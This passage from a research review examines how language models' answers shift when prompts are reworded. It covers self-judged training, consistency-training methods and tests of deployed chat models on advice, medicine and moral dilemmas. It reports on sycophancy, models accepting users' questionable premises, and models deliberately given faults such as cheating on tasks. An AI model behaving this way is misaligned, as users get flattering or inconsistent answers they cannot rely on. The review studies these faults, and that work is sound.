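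For every prompt the model wrote eight arguments, then compared each of the 28 pairs in both orders. Its instructions listed 15 criteria of quality, including whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the argument answers likely objections. These are written principles, but they concern arguments and not conduct. If swapping the order changed the winner, the researchers recorded a tie. They turned the results into scores with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties:

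$$P(y_i\succ y_j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\nu e^{s_j}},\qquad \nu>1$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength of argument $y_i$, and a larger $\nu$ makes ties more common. With two equally strong arguments and $\nu=1.5$, each wins 40% of the time and 20% of comparisons are ties. The researchers subtracted a penalty for length to get a reward $r_i$, and then compared each argument with the other seven:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac17\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

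Training made arguments with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Treating reversals as ties keeps an unreliable verdict from becoming a strong reward. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that their judge's probabilities worked much better as labels than the same verdicts rounded to a win or a loss.

The model learned to sound more certain. It wrote "must" and "should" more often, and "because" less often. On a test of everyday advice, hedged replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. The researchers then compared the trained model with its starting checkpoint, both alone and with four worked examples added to the checkpoint's prompt. They drew some examples at random from the relevant test, and others demonstrated the desired behaviour.

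| Measure | Starting model | After self-judged training | Four random examples | Four targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places, ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Verdict changes when the options swap places, clear dilemmas | 1.2% | 0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
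| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not comparable | Not comparable |

The number of reversals on ambiguous dilemmas fell by more than half, but the test swapped the order of the options rather than paraphrasing the prompt. Greater decisiveness could also explain the whole improvement, without any change in the model's sensitivity to order. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 and did not report how often the verdict changed when the order stayed the same. If a model ignored the order, a rise from about 92% to 97% in how often it gave its usual verdict would produce roughly the same fall. Greater decisiveness and lower sensitivity to order probably both played a part, but only a retest baseline could show how much each contributed.

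A test that changes the narrator is more relevant to rewording. It takes posts in which someone describes a conflict and asks who was in the wrong, and pairs each with a version told from the other side. If verdicts don't depend on the narrator, they should blame the same person both times. In about 45% of cases, the verdicts favored whoever was telling the story. This is a framing change, and some of the shift might be reasonable if a new narrator stresses different facts, but favoring both narrators is still hard to defend. Self-judged training had made verdicts steadier when the options swapped places, but it made almost no difference when the narrator changed.

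The model also became somewhat more willing to accept a user's questionable premises. It had scored its own answers on this measure, so the researchers had a frozen model with 31 billion parameters score them again. The larger model found framing acceptance in 54.3% of answers before training and 58.6% after, compared with the small model's 5.2% and 7.5%. The two models' rates differed widely, but both rose, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rely only on the direction of the change. They suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to base them on the nearest available premise, usually the one in the prompt. The evidence for the fall in accuracy on fables is stronger, because that test has a fixed answer key. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.5 to 4.8 points.

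The results from adding examples to the prompt support the suspicion that reversals are easy to reduce for the wrong reasons. Four targeted examples cut reversals to 2.1% without any training, and even random examples did better than the trained model on ambiguous dilemmas. But with random examples, the starting model accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of cases and called 103 of 587 clear dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from five. Targeted examples reduced siding with the narrator to 26.8%, so the model could be more independent than its training had made it.

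Training made the model's verdicts steadier when it gave advice but less steady when it judged arguments. The researchers showed it 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, each in both orders. Swapping the order reversed its choice on 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% after. When explicit ties are also counted, the share of pairs it left undecided rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. On pairs that both versions could decide, each agreed with human raters about 82% of the time. The 31-billion-parameter model left only 10.7% undecided, so a larger judge might have given a less noisy reward.

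Constitutional AI also uses a model both to answer and to judge, although the judge in the 2022 work did not change during reinforcement learning. If consistency in answering does not carry over to judging, even when the same model does both, a chat model that answers consistently may not critique its own drafts consistently. A developer who uses each generation of a model to label data for the next would then need to retest each generation as a judge.

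Two variations on the training, one with artificial dilemmas and one that also rewarded the model's hidden reasoning, gave the same broad result. Both kept the reduction in reversals and sided with the narrator about four points more often than the main version did. The researchers ran each version only once, so their confidence intervals don't include the variation between training runs. They also didn't train against a fixed judge or against human choices between the same arguments. The combination of firmer verdicts and unchanged deference to the narrator may therefore come from self-judgment, or from rewarding persuasive arguments, whoever the judge is.

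## Experiments that train directly for stable answers to reworded prompts

Consistency training either compares a model's answers across different wordings of a prompt, which preference training and Constitutional AI don't do, or trains the model to imitate the same answer under several wordings. These experiments show how much stability a model can gain when trained for it directly, though they don't compare self-critique with preference training. If training for consistency removes only part of the variation, training for helpfulness or harmlessness is unlikely to remove all of it.

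### Many wordings, one answer

The simplest approach is to write several versions of each training prompt and fine-tune the model to give the same correct answer to all of them. Choi's *RoParQ*, which introduced the XParaCon measure, reports that fine-tuning on paraphrased questions whose training answers included reasoning made small models about as consistent as much larger ones.

A more elaborate method also penalises differences between the model's own answers. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, call it PPCL. They trained a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters to interpret requests to a voice assistant. Given "wake me up at five am this week", it should name the intent (set an alarm) and label the details, or slots ("five am" is a time and "this week" is a date). Training minimises

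$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_C+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_P+\lambda_3\,\mathrm{JS}(\bar p_C\,\|\,\bar p_P)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary fine-tuning losses for the correct answer, one for the original prompt and one for its paraphrase. The third is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's token probabilities under the two wordings:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

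The weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ set the importance of each term. In the ibuprofen example, with one-word answers, the divergence is 0.06 between wordings with yes shares of 0.9 and 0.6, and 0.37 between wordings with yes shares of 0.9 and 0.1. The maximum possible divergence is 0.69.

Answers to paraphrases can differ in length, so Qiang and colleagues average the probabilities over each answer's tokens before comparing them. The bars over $p$ denote these averages. An average ignores word order, so "safe, not dangerous" and "dangerous, not safe" could have the same average. This is a small problem for intent labels but a larger one for advice.

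The researchers measured how much accuracy on intents and the F1 score on slots fell when they paraphrased the test requests:

| Addition to ordinary fine-tuning | Loss on intents | Loss on slots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 16.1% |
| Divergence penalty alone | 7.8% | 15.1% |
| About 6,000 paraphrases with correct answers | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| About 50,000 paraphrases with correct answers | 3.7% | 4.2% |
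| About 6,000 paraphrases and the penalty (PPCL) | 3.7% | 6.4% |

Most of the gain came from showing the model the right answer to each paraphrase. The penalty had little effect alone, but it made training on a small set of paraphrases more effective. In the earlier model of flips, showing the right answers probably raised the margin $m$ as well as reducing the sensitivity $s$, but these scores don't distinguish the two effects.

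One of the paper's examples of success also shows how faulty paraphrases can mislead training. The original request is "create an alarm for today at ten am", and the paraphrase is "set a reminder for today at ten am". Before PPCL, the model classified the paraphrase as a calendar request, which seems reasonable for a reminder. After PPCL, it set an alarm, and the researchers counted this as a correction.

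### Aligning internal states and rewarding agreement

Contrastive instruction tuning (CoIN), which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares the network's hidden states instead of its answers. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, sets out the procedure. Training works on groups of four prompts with their answers. The first is the anchor, and the second is the same request in another wording. The other two are versions of a different request with a different answer, and one of these shares the anchor's template. If $h$ is the anchor's hidden state, $h^+$ the state for its rewording and $h^-$ a state for the other request, the added loss is

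$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CoIN}}=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_{h^-}e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h^-)/\tau}}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is usually 0.05. The fraction is one third when all three similarities are equal, and about 79% when the rewording leads by 0.1. Unlike the divergence penalty, this loss also discourages the model from treating different requests alike. One glass of wine and two bottles should lead to different states even in nearly identical sentences.

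In another early method, Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on reworded instructions (*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, 2024). They then had the fine-tuned model judge its own answers to similar instructions and trained it towards the better ones, without new human preferences. This resembles AI feedback, but explicitly aims for stability under rewording.

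*Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) describes a training method that doesn't require written paraphrases. Fu and Barez noticed that the wording with the worst answer tends to lie farther from the original in the network's hidden states, although the correlation between distance and lost quality was only 0.36. Their method therefore alternates between finding a large disturbance to the hidden state that barely changes how well the model predicts the correct answer, and training the model to answer well despite it. They tested this on 100 open-ended requests with ten paraphrases each. The model's worst answer beat a GPT-4 answer 0.5 to 4 percentage points more often than with ordinary fine-tuning. This gain is modest, and it measures the quality of the worst answer rather than whether the answers agreed.

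### Six ways of training on the same data

*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compared several of these approaches under the same conditions. The researchers trained four base models, two Llamas and two Qwens with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, on 48 data sets and tested them on 11 others covering kinds of task absent from training. Every data set came with several human-written templates. For example, one test question says that someone's view of a cinema screen was blocked and asks whether whispering neighbours or a tall person caused it. Some templates ask for "the most plausible cause", while others present the question as an exercise or ask for help in choosing.

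Four of the methods differ only in how they arrange the training data into batches, the groups of examples used for each update of the model. The scores below are averages over the four models, calculated from the paper's results. They measure word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one, from 0 to 1.

| Training | Average template | Best template | Worst template | Gap between best and worst, as a share of the average |
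|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per data set | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 56% |
| All templates, shuffled | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 45% |
| All templates of an example in the same batch | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 40% |
| One template per batch | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 42% |
| PPCL | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 47% |
| CoIN | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 43% |

Sadrieh and Štefánik report that a gap of 40–57% remained with every method. The baseline, which used one template per data set, had a gap near the top of that range, so training on several templates helped but left most of the gap. Using one template per batch matched or beat the more elaborate losses in most cases. It raised the worst-template score from 0.21 to 0.36 on the smallest Llama and from 0.31 to 0.45 on the smallest Qwen. On the larger Llama, however, every method except CoIN had a lower worst-template score than the baseline.

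These figures probably overstate the effect of paraphrasing, because the templates also change the framing and the order of the options. Choosing the best and worst of up to 15 templates also exaggerates the gap on small tests, one of which has only 56 questions. The gap depends on the scoring too. For the larger Qwen trained on one template, it was 0.34 in word overlap but 0.07 in accuracy when the model only had to rank the permitted answers. The researchers prefer word overlap because users receive written answers, and a ranking can stay the same while the text changes. Accuracy on the ranking version was also only about 50% on tasks with two to four options, so that version is not a demanding test of stability.

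PPCL and CoIN did have the effects their losses were designed to produce, at least on familiar tasks. On new examples of the training tasks, the smaller Llama's average divergence between templates was 0.109 after training on one template and 0.024 after PPCL, the lowest of any method. This consistency did not carry over to unfamiliar tasks, where PPCL's divergence was 0.088, the highest of any method, compared with 0.070 for one-template training.

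CoIN failed for a different reason. It compares hidden states at the last token of the correct answer, after the model has processed it. At that token, CoIN separated reworded requests from different ones far better than any other method, with a difference in similarity of 0.74–0.79, compared with at most 0.06 for the others. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to start answering, it led by at most 0.03 on the Qwen models and not at all on the Llama models. The two wordings in a group share an answer that differs from those of the other prompts, so the model can lower the loss by matching answers without learning that the questions mean the same thing.

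The comparison may be somewhat unfair to both CoIN and PPCL. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the learning rate for each model and loss, but they took CoIN's other settings from its original paper and tuned the weight of PPCL's penalty only on the two small models.

### Do different wordings pull the model in different directions?

The researchers suggest that batches containing several versions of one example work less well because the versions produce conflicting updates. They calculated the gradient, the direction in which training would change the parameters, separately for each template. For 57% of the parameters in the smaller Llama and 64% in the larger, at least two templates produced changes in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients reduced their size by almost a fifth. The conflict was greatest in the early layers, which depend most on the prompt's surface form.

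The conflict between templates is milder than these percentages suggest. If five templates each pushed every parameter up or down at random, at least two would push in opposite directions on 94% of the parameters. The gradients pointed broadly the same way, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54. Measuring the conflict between different examples in the same template would show how much of the conflict between templates comes from wording.

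Sadrieh's thesis gives more direct evidence by removing the conflict. For each parameter, a method called Prompt-TIES discards the smallest gradients, chooses a direction by a vote weighted by gradient size, and averages only the gradients from templates that agree with that direction. On the two small models, this and a related method roughly halved the variance between templates on individual questions. With these methods, the smaller Llama lost some accuracy, while the smaller Qwen was both steadiest and most accurate. The advantage disappeared on the two larger models, which Sadrieh trained with low-rank adapters (small sets of added parameters) instead of changing all their weights.

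The variance measure excludes questions that a model gets wrong under every template, so a model can improve its score by becoming consistently wrong on a difficult question. Sadrieh examined six difficult examples by hand. In four of them, Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template, and one of those four answers was wrong.

The thesis also shows that the gap between the best and worst templates can hide much of the variation on individual questions. On average, a fixed ranking of templates left 54% of the gap on individual questions unexplained, because the best template often differed between questions. A developer therefore can't remove that variation by finding one good template. Among simple schedules, the thesis favours shuffling all templates on three of the four models, while the later paper recommends one template per batch for the most reliable gains in the worst case.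 The two works share an author, models and most of their data, so small differences between these schedules are probably not reliable.

### Training a model to answer as if the user had given no opinion

Other methods take the training target from the model itself. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two of these methods at Google DeepMind on Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For sycophancy, they paired each multiple-choice question with a version in which the user prefers a wrong answer. This changes the framing rather than paraphrasing the question, but the facts and the correct option stay the same.

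Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which other researchers had introduced earlier, works on the model's output. The model first answers a clean question, such as "What is 2+2?". Researchers then add a cue, as in "A math expert usually answers 5. What is 2+2?", and fine-tune the model to give the same answer it gave to the clean question. They don't need to supply the correct answer, and the target reflects the model's current abilities.

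Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the hidden states instead. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\mathrm{cue}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\mathrm{clean}})\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the state at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ denotes the parameters before training. The average covers every layer, but only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. The idea came from copying clean states directly into the model while it read a prompt with a cue. This copying raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Training with ACT raised it to 64%, less than half the gain from copying.

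BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. Irpan and colleagues also tried DPO, with the answer to the prompt without the cue as the preferred response and the answer to the prompt with the cue as the rejected one. DPO was extremely effective on the smallest Gemma but was the least effective method on Gemini. No human judged these pairs, so the result is little evidence about human preferences. It does show that developers can use a preference objective to train for consistency if they choose the pairs for that purpose.

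### Which parts of the network to train

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) added two more targets in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. AttCT matches the network's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. MLPCT matches activity in the layers that process each token separately. On a measure of remaining sycophancy under held-out conditions (lower is better), AttCT averaged 0.019 over five models and MLPCT averaged 0.19. Both did substantially better than BCT. ACT did best on a second sycophancy test, with a score of 0.03.

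There is some evidence that the early and middle layers matter most. When Irpan and colleagues applied ACT only to the second half of Gemma 2 2B, resistance to sycophancy was 60% instead of 64%. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, copied attention weights from trained models into the original models, one block of layers at a time. A small group of attention heads carries a cue's influence to the answer. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before these heads reproduced 49–73% of the corrected answers, while copying the layers after them reproduced at most 8%. The heads still carried most of the remaining errors, so training had apparently weakened a cue's influence without removing its route to the answer.

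### Ignoring the user when the user is right

A cue can also point to the right answer. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Gemma model and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the same questions with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT, a reinforcement-learning method. They tested the models on questions the models got wrong without help, suggesting either the correct option or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less, and the drop was about as large for correct suggestions as for wrong ones.

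This follows from the objectives, since a model can minimise all of them by ignoring the cue. Making BCT's targets depend on whether the cue was right mostly weakened the training rather than making it more selective. Rewarding correct answers instead of unchanged ones may work better. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues, who did this using reinforcement learning on cues that were right half the time. Those models kept their performance when the cue was right.

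Moving a cue such as "I believe the answer is B" to a later place in the prompt hardly changes its meaning, but it greatly reduced the benefit of training. The models were trained with the cue before the question, and when it stayed there, every method removed 80–100% of the tendency to follow wrong suggestions on the test set. When the cue came after the answer options, ACT and AttCT removed only 14–28%. Training BCT with cues in four positions extended the benefit to the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the benefit at the front. A developer who wants stable answers across wordings may therefore have to train on a wide range of them, and can't assume that the model will generalize from a narrow set.

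Two controls show that such results can mislead. After RMCT, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions that had no cue, which made it appear to resist suggestions of A, B and C. Fine-tuning Gemma on its own answers, without any cues, achieved two thirds of BCT's improvement on the trained type of cue, but the same control made Llama more likely to follow cues.

### Making a bad habit consistent

Training a model on its own answers assumes that those answers are good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when they are not. They gave open models one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. To create sycophancy, they fine-tuned models on examples in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The users in these examples were always right, but the test used wrong proposals,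 such as "I think GCD(48, 18) is 8. Is that right?"

ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average, with increases in 18 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, but its runs were too mixed to show reliably whether it increases or decreases sycophancy. Across all the methods, sycophancy fell in only a quarter of 174 runs. Consistency training usually reduced two of the other faults, cheating on tasks and a general tendency to give harmful answers after narrow training on bad advice. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces habits that are the same in every context, such as agreeing with the user, and weakens erratic ones.

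One of the seven methods, *self-refinement*, closely resembles the first stage of Constitutional AI but uses no written principles. Self-refinement raised sycophancy by 7.8 points, while training on the model's unrevised answers lowered it by 0.7. A model that tends to agree may therefore revise its answers towards agreement. Sycophancy also rose when a separate reward model chose the training answers, so the comparison doesn't favour preference training either.

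Africa and Mani suggest that their result differs from that of Irpan and colleagues because the models started out differently. Irpan and colleagues used normal models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic, whereas Africa and Mani's models had already learned to be sycophantic. This explains much of the conflict, although it isn't obvious what a model could agree with in a plain request to calculate a divisor. Irpan and colleagues also acknowledge that consistency training can make bad behaviour consistent, and recommend keeping only prompts that the model already handles well. Someone then has to decide what a good answer is, which removes part of the method's main convenience.

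The effect also depended on earlier training. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 base models but lowered it by 0.2 points in the versions already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani attribute this protection to RLHF, but those versions had also received supervised fine-tuning.

None of these experiments started from a model described as trained with self-critique. Qiang and colleagues, Sadrieh and Štefánik, and Fu and Barez started from base models, and the others used base models or ordinary instruction-trained ones. Because the starting model affected sycophancy so much, a model trained with Constitutional AI might respond quite differently to consistency training.

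## Tests of deployed chat models on opinions, advice and facts

Outside researchers can't retrain the commercial chat models people use, but they can measure how much the answers change when they reword a question. Some researchers also treat differences between companies' models as evidence about training methods, which is much harder to justify.

### Opinion questions in several wordings

Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, asked five chat models 200 opinion questions about technology, public policy, work and education. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions and five paraphrases of each. The models ran at temperature zero and had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither".

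| Model | Answers matching the majority answer | Kappa between original and paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | About 91% | 0.638 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90–91% | 0.642 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 90% | 0.665 |
| Llama 3 70B | Lower | 0.312 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Lower | 0.307 |

A model can score 90% and still be quite inconsistent. For example, it could answer half of the questions the same way in all five paraphrases and give one differing answer to each of the others. A model that answered yes or no at random would score 69%, because at least three of the five answers always match.

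The large gap in kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, doesn't mean that GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answers far more often than Claude. Solving the formula for kappa gives the agreement that chance would produce:

$$p_e=\frac{p_o-\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

If Claude and GPT-3.5 Turbo each gave matching answers to original and paraphrased prompts 90% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.70 for Claude and 0.86 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model that answered only yes or no would reach 0.86 by giving one answer 92% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 also agreed with each other on 92.9% of prompts, as they would if both said yes to nearly everything.

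Claude agreed with the other models on only 33–48% of prompts. It may often have chosen "Neither", in which case much of its stability would come from not taking sides. Alhetelah and Ahmad don't report the share of each answer, so readers can't check this. They also didn't repeat identical prompts to measure how often answers change by chance. DeepSeek's reasoning model ignores the temperature setting, so some of its answers may have changed for reasons other than the wording.

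Another difficulty is that the paraphrases can differ in meaning from the original question. In the one example the paper prints, the original question is whether higher education should be free for students. One paraphrase is about whether it would be "fair" to make university accessible "without financial burden", which could include rent and food. Another is about "publicly funded" education for "all citizens", which someone could support while still wanting students to pay part of the cost. A third is about whether governments should eliminate tuition fees. A person who thinks free university would be fair but unaffordable could consistently answer yes to the question about fairness and no to the one about fees.

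One of the two authors checked the meaning of every paraphrase, and about 7% needed small corrections. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which rewords questions from a survey of people, has a stricter rule. It excludes pairs in which the scope or strength changes, such as "everyone" for "citizens" or "necessary" for "should", and keeps 89 of 108 pairs for its main scores. Several of the paraphrases about university would probably break that rule, so some of the changed answers may have been reasonable.

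Alhetelah and Ahmad's data can't support their conclusion that alignment strategies and reasoning design matter more for stability than size alone. They say the sizes of four of the five models are not public. Their table of model characteristics describes Gemini's approach to reasoning as "Paraphrase-robust", which is the result they are trying to explain. The two models with the lowest kappa are also the two oldest, and the five differ in training data and much else.

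If exactly two of the five models share some trait, there is a one in ten chance, by luck alone, that they are the two with the lowest kappa. Dozens of traits distinguish these models, so several would probably match the results by luck. The scores also show no clear advantage for self-critique training, since Claude's kappa is barely higher than those of Gemini and DeepSeek, neither of which is known for that method.

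### Advice in difficult medical cases

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test on newer models in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* They used VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 medical dilemmas with two defensible recommendations each. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want to continue life support, but several clinicians think further procedures would be disproportionate. The model has to recommend either intensive care or comfort care.

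To test rewording, the researchers had a language model separate each case into neutral background and phrases that bear on ethical values, such as a statement of what the patient wants. They then reworded only one of these phrases at a time, aiming to change between 20% and 100% of its words. As a control, they reversed the phrase's meaning, so that a patient who had preferred treatment A now preferred treatment B. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each version ten times at temperature 1.

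| Version of the case | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| Original, asked again | 3% |
| One phrase reworded, at each of five levels | Below 9% |
| One phrase reversed in meaning | 23% |

Rewording clearly mattered much less than changing the facts. Chandak and colleagues describe the flip rates under rewording as statistically indistinguishable from the retest baseline ($p=0.58$). This is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, since a rate near 9% would be three times the baseline. Their test compares the ranks of flip rates, and most cases probably had few or no flips in either condition, so a few cases that flipped often could raise the average without changing the ranks much.

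Flips also became slightly more common as more words changed ($p=0.002$), although the number of changed words explained less than 0.3% of the variance. Wording most likely has a small effect, perhaps concentrated in a few finely balanced cases. A complete paraphrase could have a larger effect, because most of the text here stayed the same.

In the control, reversing the meaning of a phrase raised the flip rate by 20 points over the baseline, so about three quarters of the answers still matched the original recommendation. This may be reasonable, since every case involves several considerations. But if a phrase has little influence on the decision, rewording it can't have much influence either. Rewording raised the flip rate by up to 6 points, or up to 30% of the effect of reversing the meaning.

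The models were also decisive. In the main experiment, the median of the 12 models gave the same recommendation in at least nine of ten runs on 82% of the cases. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose one option, about 99% of answers still recommended one. A panel of 25 physicians disagreed much more, with neither option winning more than 70% of the votes in 24 of the 50 cases. The models were no less decisive on those cases. A patient who rewords the question and gets the same advice therefore can't tell from this whether doctors would agree with it.

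Replacing the model can affect recommendations at least as much as rewording the case. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues gave the original cases to GPT-5.6 Sol, and its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's on six of the 50. Both models are OpenAI's, so a comparison between companies can depend on which of a company's models is tested.

### Medical questions with a known answer

Facts are easier to score than advice, because if a model changes its answer to a factual question, at least one of the answers must be wrong. Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models on reworded medical exam and diagnosis questions. They compared medical models with general-purpose ones from the same families and of similar size, so that the main difference would be the medical training. That training had no consistent effect on how steady the answers were. Some medical models were among the steadiest,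 but others were no steadier than their general-purpose counterparts.

When a prompt was reworded, changes in a model's confidence were only weakly related to changes in its answer, and many models stayed overconfident even when their answers were inaccurate or unstable. A user who sees only one answer therefore can't reliably tell from its tone whether another wording would have changed it.

Some older figures are much worse. Alkaeed and colleagues cite 2024 work by Cao and colleagues, who wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a general test of chat models and found that performance varied by up to 45 points, with the largest swing in Llama-2-70B-chat. They also cite Hager and colleagues, who found that phrasing changed the performance of Llama 2 models on clinical decisions by 8–50%. Those models are several generations old, so the figures are of historical interest.

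The gap between the best and worst wording can also overstate how much wording matters. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of attempts at random, regardless of wording. If researchers pick the best and worst of ten attempts separately for each request, the best will succeed almost every time and the worst only 3% of the time. The gap would be 97 points even though wording had no effect.

### Creative requests

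A request for a poem or a slogan has no yes-or-no answer that could change with the wording, so researchers usually measure how similar the responses are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 open-ended requests and collected answers from 42 models. Embedding similarity averaged 0.821 between answers to the same prompt and 0.781 between answers to different wordings of it. Google's Gemma 2 27B compared time to a river in response to all five wordings of a request for a metaphor about time, including "Compose a metaphor centered around time".

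Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated prompts, which score only 0.1–0.2, are too easy a comparison. That comparison makes a drop of 0.04 seem tiny, but two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and roughly a length, which makes them similar even if their ideas differ. When the researchers compared answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was still 0.70–0.72.

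On that scale, the average for a repeated prompt is only about 0.11 above the level for different ideas, and rewording the prompt removes 0.04 of that, more than a third. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different prompts and the level for different ideas may be lower when the wording differs. Still, it suggests that paraphrasing changes creative answers more than the raw figures imply.

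Two answers can also contradict each other despite high similarity. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* gives the example of two explanations of a linear graph that have a similarity of 0.852 but define the term in incompatible ways. Three people who compared the meaning of the two answers gave them an average of 3 out of 5. A similarity of 0.781 between paraphrases is therefore weak evidence that a model would give steady advice.

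Models do respond when a new wording asks for something different. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models on 12 topics with five framing changes, such as asking for a metaphor from "a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery". The most effective change reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. But the share of answers it couldn't classify roughly doubled, and the number of distinct ideas didn't reliably increase.

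### Moral stories told from another point of view

Framing changes affect moral judgments much more than surface edits do. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models assigned blame to the narrator, the other party, both or neither. Another model then altered the stories. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Changes to the point of view retold the story in the first or third person, without the forum's jargon.

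| Model | Three identical runs not unanimous | Flips after surface edits | Flips after a new point of view | Flips when instructions move to the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 21% |
| Average | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.5% |

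van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the first column as a noise floor and conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond it. But that column counts how often *any* of three runs differed, whereas the flip rates compare a single answer with the majority of those runs. If a model gives its usual verdict 95% of the time, three runs fail to agree 14% of the time, but a further run differs from their majority only about 6% of the time. The comparable baseline here is probably 3–5% on average, not 8.3%. Surface edits therefore seem to have a small effect of their own, most clearly in GPT-4.1, whose flip rate exceeds even the inflated baseline.

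The effect of point of view is far too large to be noise. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, and retelling it in the first person without the forum's language changed 21.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 altered stories, covering every type of change, and agreed that each kept the original conflict. A change in point of view may still justify reading a story differently, because a first-person narrator may have left something out.

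The judging instructions might explain part of the effect. The paper describes them as tailored to each format in one place and as identical in another. Instructions alone can change verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts on 100 unaltered stories, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%.

When models were given only the story, with no instructions, 55% of their verdicts changed. The share that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, as models turned to sympathy and practical advice. Another language model sorted these free-form replies into categories, and even two people agreed on the category only 66% of the time, so some of the changes are scoring errors. But ordinary users don't ask for a verdict from a fixed list, so tests that require one may be a poor guide to the answers those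 users get.

Small additions to a story could also change whom the models blamed. In one post, the narrator had tried to talk an anxious girlfriend out of drinking tea with caffeine, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed the narrator. Simple flattery of the user should have made them less likely to do so. Across the whole data set, self-justification also made models slightly more likely to blame the narrator.

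Models changed their verdicts most often on stories where their answers already varied when the same prompt was repeated. This fits the explanation of flips given earlier. It also makes average flip rates hard to compare across studies, because they depend on how many close cases each test includes.

### Moral proposals with and without "not"

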